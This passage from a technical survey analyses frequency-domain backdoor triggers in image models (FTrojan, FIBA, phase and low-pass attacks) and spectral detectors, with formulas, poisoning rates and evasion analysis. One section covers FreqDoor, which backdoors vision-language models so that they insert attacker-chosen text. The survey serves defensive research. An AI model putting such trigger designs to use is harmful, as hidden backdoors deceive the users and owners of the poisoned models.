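It might also help to look at each class separately, because relabelled poison collects in the target class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which uses "spectral" in the other sense and studies a network's internal features, gives the poisoned share of that class as

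$$\frac{p}{q+p},$$

where $p$ is the poisoning rate and $q$ is the class's original share of the dataset. With ten equal classes and 5% poisoning, a third of the target class is poisoned. A detector with a 12% false-positive rate would flag about 41% of that class and 12% of the others, which would be hard to miss. At 0.3% poisoning, the target class would stand at about 14.5%, and ordinary differences between classes could easily hide that.

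### Wrong flags and missed triggers in practice

The harm from a false positive depends on where the defender uses the detector. If it screens inputs to a deployed model, a 12% false positive rate means rejecting about one in eight clean images of traffic signs. A false positive during training set filtering only leaves the model with one fewer image to learn from.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) measured the cost in the second case. It used Zeng and colleagues' detector as one of its baselines, removed every flagged picture and trained a new network on the rest. On GTSRB with no poison at all, the detector flagged 34% of the training set, yet accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.7%. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 0.8% and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.7%. (The 0.8% may be flattering, since Zeng and colleagues built their detector from the same CIFAR-10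 training pictures.)

Missed triggers mattered much more. The table gives the share of poisoned training images that the detector caught and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining on the remaining images.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, ASR afterwards | GTSRB, caught | GTSRB, ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Dynamic | 99.3% | 6.8% | 84.8% | 14.1% |
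| Blend | 90.7% | 33.7% | 93.6% | 75.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 78.0% | 20.5% | 79.7% | 55.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 65.3% | 98.5% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| SIG | 41.0% | 67.3% | 63.5% | 39.2% |
| WaNet | 6.1% | 86.3% | 33.9% | 52.0% |

The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image. The two "Adap" attacks leave the correct label on some triggered images, which makes the link between trigger and target harder to detect with defences that analyse the trained network.

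The Blend result on GTSRB is the most worrying. The detector removed 93.6% of the poisoned images, but the attack still worked three times in four, compared with 98.2% of the time with no defence. A few remaining poisoned images can evidently be enough for the attack to work, so a detection rate above 90% does not guarantee a safe training set.

A detector may also do worse on a training set than on submitted pictures, even for the same attack. Tajalli and colleagues note that the adaptive attacks use weaker triggers in training than at test time. A detector scanning the training set therefore has only the weaker triggers to find.

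### The detector's blind spot for warping

The detector consistently fails to find images poisoned by WaNet. All five of the random alterations it is trained on add something to a picture, such as an edge, noise or part of another picture. None of them softens a picture or shifts its contents, so the detector has no examples from which to learn that a smooth warp is suspicious. Warping may still leave a trace in the spectrum. Tajalli and colleagues make the more general point that a trigger that evades one defence may still have a measurable footprint.

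One detail of the WaNet test supports this explanation. The detector flagged 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures counted as clean under WaNet, compared with 0.8% when there was no attack. A WaNet attacker also adds "cover" pictures, which have the correct label and a randomly disturbed version of the warp. In *BaDExpert* these make up 10% of the training set. If the proportion was similar here, catching nearly all of the cover pictures would roughly account for the extra flags. A disturbed warp is rougher than the trigger's warp, so it would leave more high-frequency detail.

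### Tests on submitted pictures

*BaDExpert* reports a test of Zeng and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 detector at the input of a working model, counting every refused clean picture as an error. With no attack, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, so the detector refused about 3% of clean pictures, close to the 2.3% derived above. The detector stopped BadNets completely and cut Blend's success rate from 91.9% to 10.8%. It reduced the success rate much less for SIG (82.7% to 43.5%) and hardly at all for WaNet (93.7% to 86.5%).

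The same paper reports an average AUROC of only 73.1% for the detector over twelve attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. This low average looks inconsistent with the other results. A detector that catches every BadNets image while rejecting 3% of clean ones must have an AUROC of at least 97% on those images, but the paper reports 75.1% for BadNets.

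The likely reason is that the AUROC comes from a different set of pictures, which includes noisy copies. Gaussian noise is one of the alterations that the detector learned to flag. Suppose that half of the clean pictures are noisy and tie with the triggered ones for the most suspicious score. The AUROC is then

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75,$$

and eight of the twelve attacks have values between 74.5% and 75.1%. If this is right, the low average says little about how well the detector finds triggers in ordinary pictures. It would instead show that the detector cannot tell a trigger from harmless noise, which is a problem for a camera in poor light.

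### Recent triggers and later detectors

Later papers seem to have mostly rebuilt or reused this detector instead of designing a different one for image spectra. In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) trained a version on known trigger patterns, so the defender needs clean pictures and examples of triggers to add to them. It let through 98.54% of clean German signs and every clean picture in Animal10, a set of animal photographs. It caught at least 98.7% of pictures from BadNets, ISSBA (which uses a neural network to hide a different trigger in each picture), BppAttack (which reduces the number of colour levels) and FIBA.

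FIBA writes its trigger directly into the frequency domain, so this is some evidence that the detector can detect such attacks. But this version of FIBA heavily altered the images of German signs, with a PSNR of only 14.6 decibels, so a fainter trigger might be harder to detect.

The detector again missed most WaNet images, catching 6.1% on German signs and 4.4% on Animal10. The paper's own trigger changes only a small subset of the frequencies. The detector flagged 1.46% of the German signs that carried this trigger, the same rate as for clean signs, so it could not recognise the trigger on this dataset.

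Three tests of nominally the same method on German traffic signs gave false-positive rates of 1.5%, 12% and 34%. The detectors were trained on different images and the tests used different parts of the dataset, so none of these figures is the method's "true" rate. A defender would have to measure the rate on their own clean images.

A detector that needed no substitute triggers could avoid some of these problems. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues cite one, *Don't FREAK Out* (2023), and say it clusters images by their frequency responses without knowing the trigger or the target label. But it measures which frequencies the trained network is sensitive to for each image, so it needs the network as well as the image.

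Attackers can build a spectral detector too. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) describes training a classifier on similar random alterations, then using it to guide the design of triggers that pass as clean. Detection rates are high for BadNets, Blend and the other early triggers, but their designers had no such detector to evade.

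## How are triggers written directly into DCT or Fourier coefficients?

The triggers in Zeng and colleagues' survey left high-frequency traces by accident, because their designers created them as changes to pixels. In 2021, three groups published attacks that deliberately choose which coefficients to change. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) presented FTrojan, which adds a fixed amount to two DCT coefficients. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, mix part of one picture's Fourier spectrum into another's. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, overwrite the Fourier coefficients to which a network is most sensitive.

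| | FTrojan | FIBA | Check Your Other Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform | DCT in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels | DFT of the whole picture | DFT of the whole picture |
| Channels | Two colour channels, not brightness | Every channel | Red, green and blue separately |
| Change | Adds a fixed amount | Mixes in another picture's amplitude and keeps the phase | Replaces the coefficient with a fixed value |
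| Frequencies | One middle, one very high | Low | Those the network is most sensitive to |
| Attacker | Supplies some training data | Trains the model | Trains the model |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 10% to 30%, depending on the task | Mostly 0.1% to 3% |

All three groups wanted triggers that people would overlook. Hiding the trigger from spectral inspection was a secondary concern, and each design leaves a different kind of trace in the spectrum.

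### FTrojan

FTrojan starts by converting a picture from red, green and blue (RGB) to YUV, a format with one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V). People notice fine variations in colour less than fine variations in brightness, so the attack leaves Y alone. It divides U and V into blocks, takes the DCT of each block and adds a constant $m$ to two coefficients:

$$D'(u,v)=D(u,v)+m\qquad\text{for }(u,v)=(15,15)\text{ and }(31,31).$$

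It then reverses both conversions to get an ordinary picture. Wang and colleagues set $m$ to 30 for 32×32-pixel pictures, which contain one block, and to 50 for 224×224-pixel pictures, which contain 49 blocks.

The attacker supplies 5% of the training images, with false labels, and neither sees nor controls the network. The conference version of the paper, *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, calls this a black-box attack.

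Adding a constant to a coefficient is the same as adding one fixed pattern to the pixels, so an attacker can compute the pattern once and add it to any picture. FTrojan is therefore similar to the sinusoidal SIG attack, differing mainly in frequency, colour channels and strength.

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same additive idea to the DFT, with an outside trainer poisoning 10% of the data. The idea comes from digital watermarking, which hides a mark in a picture's spectrum. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a trigger at a tenth of full strength still reached an ASR of 98.5%, but the network needed 48 passes through the training data to learn it, compared with three at full strength.

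### One coefficient in pixels

How much does a change of 30 alter the picture? In a 32 by 32 block, the orthonormal weights for any coefficient with $u$ and $v$ above zero multiply to $2/32=1/16$. The change to a pixel is then

$$\delta(r,c)=\frac{30}{16}\cos\frac{(2r+1)u\pi}{64}\cos\frac{(2c+1)v\pi}{64},\qquad |\delta(r,c)|\le 1.875.$$

No pixel moves by more than about 1.9 of the 255 levels. The squared pixel changes add up to $30^2=900$, so

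$$\text{MSE}=\frac{900}{1024}\approx 0.88,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{0.88}\approx 48.7\text{ dB}.$$

Rounding makes the result less smooth than the formula alone would. At either of FTrojan's positions, rounding returns about 41% of the pixels to their original values, while about 46% change by one level and 14% by two. The PSNR falls only slightly, to 48.1 decibels, because the changes rounded up offset those rounded to zero. The rounding errors also spread a little energy over the other coefficients.

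The DCT formula in Wang and colleagues' paper has $2/\sqrt N$ where the orthonormal version has $\sqrt{2/N}$. This is probably a misprint, since their measured PSNR values fit the orthonormal scale. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (Yue, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the orthonormal version.

### From 48.7 to 41 decibels

Wang and colleagues report a PSNR of 40.9 decibels for FTrojan on CIFAR-10, almost 8 below the figure for one coefficient. The second coefficient accounts for 3 of those decibels. The two cosine patterns are orthogonal, so their squared changes add up to 1,800 and the PSNR falls to 45.7. This matches the PSNR measured on CIFAR-10 for a variant of FTrojan that writes the two coefficients directly into the red, green and blue channels.

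The default version writes the same pattern $P$ into both U and V, and the conversion back to RGB enlarges it. With the weights of a standard conversion, red changes by $1.402P$, green by $-1.058P$ and blue by $1.772P$. The mean squared change grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1.402^2+1.058^2+1.772^2}{3}\approx 2.07,$$

which costs another 3.2 decibels and leaves 42.5. The last 1.6 decibels may come from rounding and clipping, or from a slightly different conversion. The conversion formulas in the paper contain sign errors, so they can't settle the question.

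The RGB variant has a higher PSNR than the default on all four colour datasets, although Wang and colleagues describe it as less faithful to the original. Adding the same amount to red, green and blue changes only brightness, and the eye is more sensitive to brightness than to colour. PSNR doesn't account for this difference, so FTrojan's default scores lower for putting the trigger in colour.

### FTrojan's results

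| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FTrojan | ASR | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40% | 99.36% | 99.94% | not given |
| GTSRB | 97.20% | 96.63% | 99.25% | 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.12% | 86.05% | 99.97% | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, 16 classes | 79.60% | 78.63% | 99.38% | 37.7 |
| PubFig, 60 people | 89.50% | 88.62% | 99.83% | 37.7 |

(MNIST is greyscale, so its trigger goes into the only channel.)

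These results average 99.67% for ASR and 0.71 percentage points for the loss of clean accuracy. The paper reports averages of 98.78% and 0.56 points for the default attack, but 98.78% is the average over all five variants in the table. The default attack was therefore slightly more effective, and slightly more damaging to clean accuracy, than reported.

ASR depended on the position of the coefficients. With the size of the change held at 30, a trigger at $(28,28)$ reached an ASR of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on German signs, compared with 70.9% and 44.7% at $(4,4)$. This fits the score that Yang and colleagues use for how far a pattern stands out from natural variation, since photographs vary far more at low frequencies. But ASR did not rise steadily with frequency. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 70.9% at $(4,4)$ to 13.7% at $(8,8)$.

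### Finding FTrojan in the spectrum

Wang and colleagues tested whether a defender could find the poisoned images from their frequency coefficients. They standardised the coefficients, ran three general-purpose outlier detectors and ranked the images from most to least unusual. About 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned. Since 5% of the dataset was poisoned, this was barely better than picking images at random.

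The result is weaker evidence of stealth than it looks. An outlier detector searches for images that are unusual overall, so it can miss FTrojan, which changes only two coefficients in each of two channels. But FTrojan changes them in the same direction every time, and a defender could exploit this by averaging the signed coefficients over a whole class.

In clean photographs, the average at $(15,15)$ should be close to zero, because flipping a picture from left to right reverses the sign of any DCT coefficient with an odd $v$. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about a third of CIFAR-10's target class carries the trigger, so the class average would shift by about 10. Even if clean coefficients had a standard deviation of 30, as large as the trigger, the average of 7,500 images would have a standard error of only about 0.4, so the shift would be easy to detect. It would reveal the poisoned class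 and the coefficient, but not which images to remove.

In larger pictures, FTrojan's trigger would also show up as a regular grid of dots on an averaged Fourier map, because the pattern repeats in every block. A picture 224 pixels wide contains seven copies in each direction, so the pattern has DFT energy only at multiples of seven cycles, or at one coefficient in 49. An attacker could make the grid less regular by poisoning fewer blocks. Wang and colleagues still got an ASR of 90.6% on their ImageNet subset with only nine randomly chosen blocks poisoned.

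### FIBA

FIBA was designed for medical images, where a model may have to label every pixel and not just the whole picture. A sticker that covers part of a tumour destroys the information needed to label those pixels, and a warp moves the tumour's outline. Feng and colleagues wanted a trigger that left the layout intact, so they kept the phase and changed only the amplitude.

The attacker chooses one trigger picture $t$, in their experiments an everyday photograph. For each image $x$ to be poisoned, FIBA computes both Fourier spectra and mixes the amplitudes inside a low-frequency square:

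$$A'(u,v)=(1-\alpha)A_x(u,v)+\alpha A_t(u,v)\qquad\text{for }|u|\le\beta H,\ |v|\le\beta W.$$

The amplitude outside the square does not change. The attack then combines $A'$ with the original phase $\varphi_x$ and inverts the transform. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.10, so the square contains about 4% of the coefficients. They set the mixing ratio $\alpha$ to 0.15 or 0.20.

The change in the spectrum is

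$$F(\delta)=\alpha\,(A_t-A_x)\,e^{i\varphi_x}$$

inside the square and zero elsewhere. Unlike FTrojan's pattern, it depends on the image. Where the image already has about the same amplitude as the trigger picture, nothing much happens.

The paper describes two settings for such an attack: a hospital that hands patient data to an outside company for training, and federated learning, in which several parties jointly train a model on their own data. Without a special training procedure, pictures other than $t$ set off the backdoor 83% of the time, presumably because many photographs have similar low-frequency amplitudes. Feng and colleagues therefore added images mixed with other photographs and kept their correct labels. This cut accidental activation to 7% and lowered the ASR by only 0.36 percentage points. With these additions, a fifth of the training images on the classification task are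 altered, half of them with correct labels.

| Task | Clean performance, no attack | Clean performance, FIBA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC-2019), eight classes | 86.15% accuracy | 85.43% accuracy | 99.53% |
| Kidney tumours in CT scans (KiTS-19) | 56.19% overlap with true tumour | 54.54% overlap | 71.44% of tumour pixels |
| Artifacts in endoscopy video (EAD-2019) | 19.43% mean average precision | 19.47% | 16.63% of artifact boxes |

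An attack succeeded on the CT scans if the model labelled tumour pixels as healthy kidney, and on the endoscopy video if it identified an artifact as an instrument. The case for preserving phase is strongest on the CT scans, where WaNet had a success rate of only 21.66% and the BadNets patch 58.99%. On endoscopy, FIBA was barely ahead of simple blending, at 16.32%, and both attacks failed most of the time.

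Low frequencies were not essential for classification. A high-frequency variant of FIBA still reached an ASR of 98.43% on skin lesions.

### Finding FIBA in the spectrum

FIBA adds no high-frequency energy by design, so there is no obvious reason why detectors trained on stickers and noise would find it. Each altered amplitude lies between the amplitudes of two real pictures, so it is plausible on its own. Across many poisoned images, though, the amplitudes inside the square move towards those of the same trigger picture. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, their spread also shrinks by 15%.

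*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) nevertheless describes FIBA's trigger as visible in the frequency domain, and the DCT detector in *3S-Attack* caught nearly all of FIBA's images. Neither finding contradicts the formula, because the mixing stops abruptly at the edge of the square, clipping can create new high frequencies, and the detector's test used heavily altered images.

### Fourier heatmaps

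Hammoud and Ghanem chose their coefficients by mapping the network's error rates with a Fourier heatmap, a method they took from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues.

Let $U_{ij}$ be a real-valued wave whose DFT is zero except at $(i,j)$ and its partner on the opposite side of the map. Every wave has the same total size, with squared pixel values that sum to 1. For a chosen strength $\epsilon$ and a random sign $s$, the value on the heatmap is

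$$h(i,j)=\Pr\big[f(x+\epsilon sU_{ij})\ne y\big].$$

To make the map, one adds the wave for each pair $(i,j)$ in turn to a batch of test images and counts the errors. A high value means that a small disturbance at that frequency often changes the model's prediction.

The added waves are all the same size, but the natural signal is stronger at some frequencies than others, so the map reflects both what the network has learned and how power is distributed in photographs. A frequency could look unimportant only because the added wave is too weak to change a strong natural component much.

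### Check Your Other Door

The attacker here is an outside trainer, as in the *BadNets* scenario. The trainer first trains a clean network, draws its Fourier heatmap and selects the set $K$ of the most sensitive coefficients. The trainer then gives these coefficients a fixed value in every poisoned image:

$$F'(u,v)=\begin{cases}a & (u,v)\in K\\ F(u,v) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a different $a$ for each colour channel. After relabelling the poisoned images, the trainer trains a second network on the whole set. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, $K$ contained 100 of the 1,024 coefficients on CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 of the 50,176 on ImageNet.

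The attack replaces coefficients, so the change to the pixels depends on each image's original coefficients at those frequencies. Hammoud and Ghanem compare the attack to stamping a patch, but in the frequency domain.

| Dataset, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoning | ASR, 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 94.38% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.95% | 76.05% | 98.99% |
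| GTSRB | 97.11% | 97.25% | 98.62% |
| ImageNet | 67.51% | 67.13% | 87.74% |

The PSNR was 47.3 decibels for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and 43.2 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Results were mixed at the lowest poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the training set (50 images) gave an ASR of 1.5% for ResNet-18 but 87.0% for DenseNet121.

A defender who looked for repeated values in an image's Fourier transform would have a good chance of finding the trigger without knowing $a$ or $K$. A poisoned CIFAR-10 image has 100 coefficients with the same value, apart from rounding and clipping, in each colour channel. They also share a phase, because a coefficient and its conjugate partner can be equal in a real-valued image only if both are real numbers. Natural coefficients vary widely in amplitude and phase. Hammoud and Ghanem argue that simply inspecting the Fourier transform may not expose the poisoned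 images, because the attacker can choose any value for $a$. Their argument is reasonable if the defender looks only at the amplitude of one coefficient in one image.

Yue and colleagues also set coefficients to target values. Their attacker only supplies data and keeps the labels correct. The attack's ASR was above 90%, with a PSNR of 24.1 decibels on CIFAR-10 and 26.9 on STL-10, whose images are somewhat larger. Here too, poisoned images share coefficient values that clean images would not.

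### Does the choice of frequencies matter?

To test whether the heatmap was useful, Hammoud and Ghanem trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet poisoned with four other sets of coefficients, two chosen at random and two made up of the least sensitive ones.

| Coefficients | PSNR (dB) | ASR, 1% poisoning | ASR, 2% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.26 | 87.74% | 98.01% |
| Random, set 1 | 47.62 | 53.91% | 60.49% |
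| Random, set 2 | 46.62 | 56.88% | 66.11% |
| Least sensitive, set 1 | 51.23 | 22.58% | 55.96% |
| Least sensitive, set 2 | 31.23 | 0.31% | 92.81% |

The most sensitive coefficients clearly did best at 1% poisoning. Their comparison with the random sets is fairly good because the PSNR values are within a decibel, but the most sensitive set has about 1,000 coefficients and each random set has 250.

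The results for the least sensitive sets are harder to interpret. The trigger in set 1 had about 40% of the main attack's squared pixel change, so it might have failed partly because it was fainter. The trigger in set 2 had about 40 times the main attack's squared change, and its total size was roughly five times the limit that Hammoud and Ghanem set for ImageNet. It almost never worked at 1% poisoning but worked 93% of the time at 2%. A network can evidently learn a trigger in its least sensitive frequencies, but it may need more poisoned examples or a larger change.

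ResNet-18 on ImageNet is also unusually hard to attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the main attack had an ASR of 0.17% on this network and between 84.7% and 96.0% on the other four. The choice of coefficients might matter less for a network that learns the trigger easily.

The heatmap may not have to come from the victim's network. In another experiment, Hammoud and Ghanem attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with coefficients and values chosen for three other networks. At 0.4% poisoning, ASR was between 93.6% and 95.2%, compared with 85.1% in the main experiment, which used ResNet-18's own heatmap. Someone who only supplies data could probably use a substitute network, so the outside trainer's extra access may be unnecessary.

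It is unclear whether these coefficients are effective because they are sensitive. Hammoud and Ghanem note that the random and least sensitive sets include low frequencies, where natural images vary more and a trigger stands out less. A fairer control would have used random high-frequency coefficients at the same PSNR. If these had worked as well as the most sensitive ones, the heatmap would have been useful mainly for finding high frequencies.

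### Phase triggers

FIBA leaves the phase alone. *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* takes the opposite approach. Its attack, FDPS, separates colour from brightness as FTrojan does, takes the DFT of the two colour channels and shifts the phase of selected middle and high frequencies. In general, a shift by an angle $\theta$ gives

$$F'(u,v)=A(u,v)\,e^{i(\varphi(u,v)+\theta)},$$

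with a shift of $-\theta$ for the partner coefficient. FDPS then discards any poisoned image that a learned measure of visual similarity rates as too different from the original.

The amplitude stays the same, apart from rounding and clipping, so an ordinary Fourier amplitude map would show almost nothing. The size of the change is

$$|F'(u,v)-F(u,v)|=2A(u,v)\left|\sin\frac{\theta}{2}\right|.$$

The change a phase shift makes at a given frequency is proportional to the amplitude already there, so it does nothing at a frequency the picture lacks. This helps keep the change small, since photographs have little energy at high frequencies, especially in the colour channels.

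A defender could look at the phases instead, but checking one frequency at a time may not be enough. If natural phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding the same angle to all of them leaves them spread evenly. The defender would have to look at relationships between coefficients or channels. For example, the colour edges in a poisoned picture might no longer line up with its brightness edges. The DCT doesn't separate amplitude from phase, so a DCT detector could in principle respond to the shift even though a map of Fourier amplitudes would not.

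With ResNet-18, FDPS had an ASR of 99.33% on CIFAR-10 and 99.12% on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell from 95.00% to 94.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.20% to 99.15% on the signs. A poisoning rate of 2% was enough for an ASR of 99% on the signs. FTrojan's ASRs in the same tests were similar, at 99.26% and 98.90%, so the main advantage the paper reports is visual similarity.

### FreqDoor

The most recent of these attacks, *FreqDoor* (September 2026), applies FIBA's amplitude mixing to vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. The attacker wants the model to insert a chosen piece of text into an otherwise sensible caption or answer. The prompt contains no trigger.

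The attacker has full access to the model, as a company offering to fine-tune it might. The attack trains only the projector, a small component that passes information from the image encoder to the language model, and poisons 40% of the training examples. This poisoning rate is far higher than in most attacks on classifiers, and it is unrealistic for someone who can only add images to a public dataset. The table shows the share of triggered images that produced the attacker's text.

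| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

The rest of the reply usually remained useful. On VQAv2, the backdoored BLIP-2 scored 56.1% on clean pictures and 56.0% on triggered ones after the inserted text was removed. Both scores come from the backdoored model, so they don't show how much ability it lost during the attacker's training.

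*FreqDoor* also tests which frequencies activate a backdoor that a model has already learned. InstructBLIP produced the attacker's text 50.4% of the time when given only the low-frequency part of the trigger, compared with 4.0% for the middle part and 3.2% for the high part. However, the low part also changed the picture much more, with a PSNR of 29.2 decibels, compared with 45.6 for the middle part and 47.7 for the high part. Its squared pixel change was over 40 times that of the middle part, so the test doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the size of the change. The test also doesn't show that a model trained on a high-frequency trigger would fail to learn it.

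### PSNR values from different papers

Feng and colleagues give no PSNR for FIBA, so the published figures come from other groups, which tested the attack on different kinds of images. Hammoud and Ghanem report 18.1 decibels on ImageNet and 19.4 on CIFAR-10, and *3S-Attack* reports 14.6 on German traffic signs. All three are poor scores for an attack that Feng and colleagues call invisible.

The mixing ratio can greatly change how visible the trigger is and how often the attack succeeds. In *FreqDoor*, raising the trigger picture's share of the amplitude from 5% to 35% lowered the PSNR from about 33 to 21 decibels. For InstructBLIP, the attack success rate was 31.6% at a 5% share and 84.4% at the default of 15%. A paper could therefore make amplitude mixing look nearly invisible or highly effective through its choice of ratio.

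The choice of trigger picture also affects how much FIBA changes an image, because its low-frequency square includes average brightness. If the trigger picture is 50 levels brighter than the original on average, a mixing ratio of 0.15 brightens the whole image by 7.5 levels. This limits the PSNR to 30.6 decibels even if no other coefficient changes. The dark background of a CT scan and a bright outdoor photograph could easily differ by more than 50 levels.

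FTrojan's PSNR also varies. Wang and colleagues report 37.7 decibels on their ImageNet subset, while Hammoud and Ghanem report 44.9 on ImageNet. The 7-decibel gap means that the squared error was about five times as large in Wang and colleagues' version. Ranking attacks by PSNR is informative only if the same group ran them on the same images and reported the ASR at those settings.

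## How are triggers confined to low frequencies?

The simplest way to make a smooth trigger is to blur an existing one. Zeng and colleagues tried this by passing five patterns, a mixture of random patches and photographs, through a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes rapid ones. The blurred triggers worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, their ASR averaged 75.54% and clean accuracy averaged 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for a network trained on clean data.

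### What blurring does to a trigger

Blurring a trigger $\delta$ with a filter $g$ multiplies the two spectra:

$$F(\delta * g)=F(\delta)\cdot F(g),$$

where $F(g)$ is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. The trigger loses most of its high-frequency energy, which for a small patch can be nearly half of the total.

The rest of the trigger lies where photographs vary most, which probably makes it harder to learn. Yang and colleagues score a trigger by dividing its energy at each frequency by the power of natural images at that frequency. If that power falls as $1/f^\alpha$, moving a wave of fixed size from frequency $k_2$ down to $k_1$ multiplies its score by $(k_1/k_2)^\alpha$. A tenfold drop in frequency cuts the score by a factor of 100 if $\alpha$ is 2, and by a factor of 500 if $\alpha$ is 2.70, the value that Mao and Li measured on CIFAR-10.

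The loss of clean accuracy may have a related cause. A faint, smooth pattern can look like ordinary shading. If the network can't tell the two apart, the poisoned images are in effect mislabeled images, and they made up a tenth of the training set.

### Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues then looked for a pattern that was smooth but that a network would still learn. They described this as an optimisation problem with two levels. The outer level chooses the trigger:

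$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(x_i+\delta,\,y_{\text{target}};\,\theta_p)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta;g).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the desired label. $\Omega$ measures the trigger's roughness relative to the filter $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much roughness counts. The weights $\theta_p$ come from the inner level, which trains the network on clean and poisoned images together:

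$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big(\sum_i L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_j L(x_j+\delta,\,y_{\text{target}};\theta)\Big).$$

Solving this exactly would mean training a new network after every change to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by searching with a single network already trained on clean data. The search starts with a blank trigger and goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the network doesn't give the target label to an image with the current trigger, the search computes the pixel changes that would push the network towards that label, smooths them with $g$ and adds them to the trigger. After each pass, the most common wrong label becomes the new target. The search stops when the trigger causes the network to misclassify a large enough share of the images.

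Filtering every update keeps sharp spikes from building up in the trigger. Zeng and colleagues also tried checking smoothness only after the search, but the spikes easily exceeded the limit.

Adding the trigger can push some pixels outside the allowed range. Zeng and colleagues rescale the poisoned image to fit, since clipping would distort the trigger. The rescaling also changes the rest of the image. If each image is rescaled separately, the darkest value in every poisoned image is exactly 0 and the brightest exactly 1, which a defender could check without a frequency transform.

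| Trigger, 10% poisoning | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, CIFAR-10 (average of five) | 85.50% | 76.29% | 75.54% |
| Optimised, CIFAR-10 | 85.50% | 84.54% | 97.25% |
| Optimised, German signs | 97.45% | 97.42% | 97.86% |

On CIFAR-10, the optimised trigger reached an ASR of about 95% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), when the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. The search looks for patterns that already mislead a clean network, so the trigger probably uses features that such networks learn early anyway.

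It also makes the 97.25% harder to interpret, because a pattern found this way may fool a network without a backdoor. The paper doesn't report an ASR for an unpoisoned network, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the poisoning. The search also used a network with the same design as the victim. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training set and the target model, but someone who only supplies data would know much less.

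The average DCT map of images with the optimised trigger looks like that of natural images, although the group's own detector still detected some of the triggered images.

### A trigger made by removing detail

In *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a low-pass attack whose trigger is the absence of fine detail above a chosen frequency. The attack removes this detail and adds nothing to the image.

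The attack computes the DFT of each colour channel, keeps the coefficients within a radius $r$ of zero frequency and sets the others to zero:

$$F'(u,v)=\begin{cases}F(u,v) & \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker is an outside trainer, who filters 1% of the training images in this way and gives them the target label.

| Dataset | Image width | Largest possible radius | Trigger radius | Clean accuracy | ASR |
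|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 14 | 12 | 99.37% | 99.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 16 | 12 | 87.74% | 97.10% |
| German signs | 32 | 16 | 13 | 98.47% | 98.27% |
| CelebA faces | 64 | 32 | 25 | 77.92% | 99.62% |

The trigger radii in the table are the largest that did not reduce ASR or clean accuracy. A larger radius removes less detail and makes the trigger harder to see. The PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 32.9 decibels.

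At first, images filtered at a slightly different radius also set off the backdoor, and presumably some naturally soft photographs would too. So Liu and colleagues added a "precision mode" that also trains on images filtered at nearby radii, with their correct labels. The network then responds mainly to the exact radius, though the ASR is slightly lower. FIBA adds training images mixed with other photographs for the same purpose.

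### Is the missing detail a trace?

This attack changes only the high frequencies of an image, although the paper calls it a low-frequency attack. The difference between the original and the poisoned image is exactly the detail the filter removed, which is why Liu and colleagues' difference images show the outlines of objects.

We can estimate how obvious this is from the published PSNR. In a 32 by 32 image, 441 of the 1,024 DFT coefficients lie within a radius of 12, so the attack sets the other 583 to zero. A PSNR of 32.9 decibels corresponds to

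$$\text{MSE}=\frac{255^2}{10^{3.29}}\approx 33.3,\qquad \frac{1024\times 33.3}{583}\approx 59.$$

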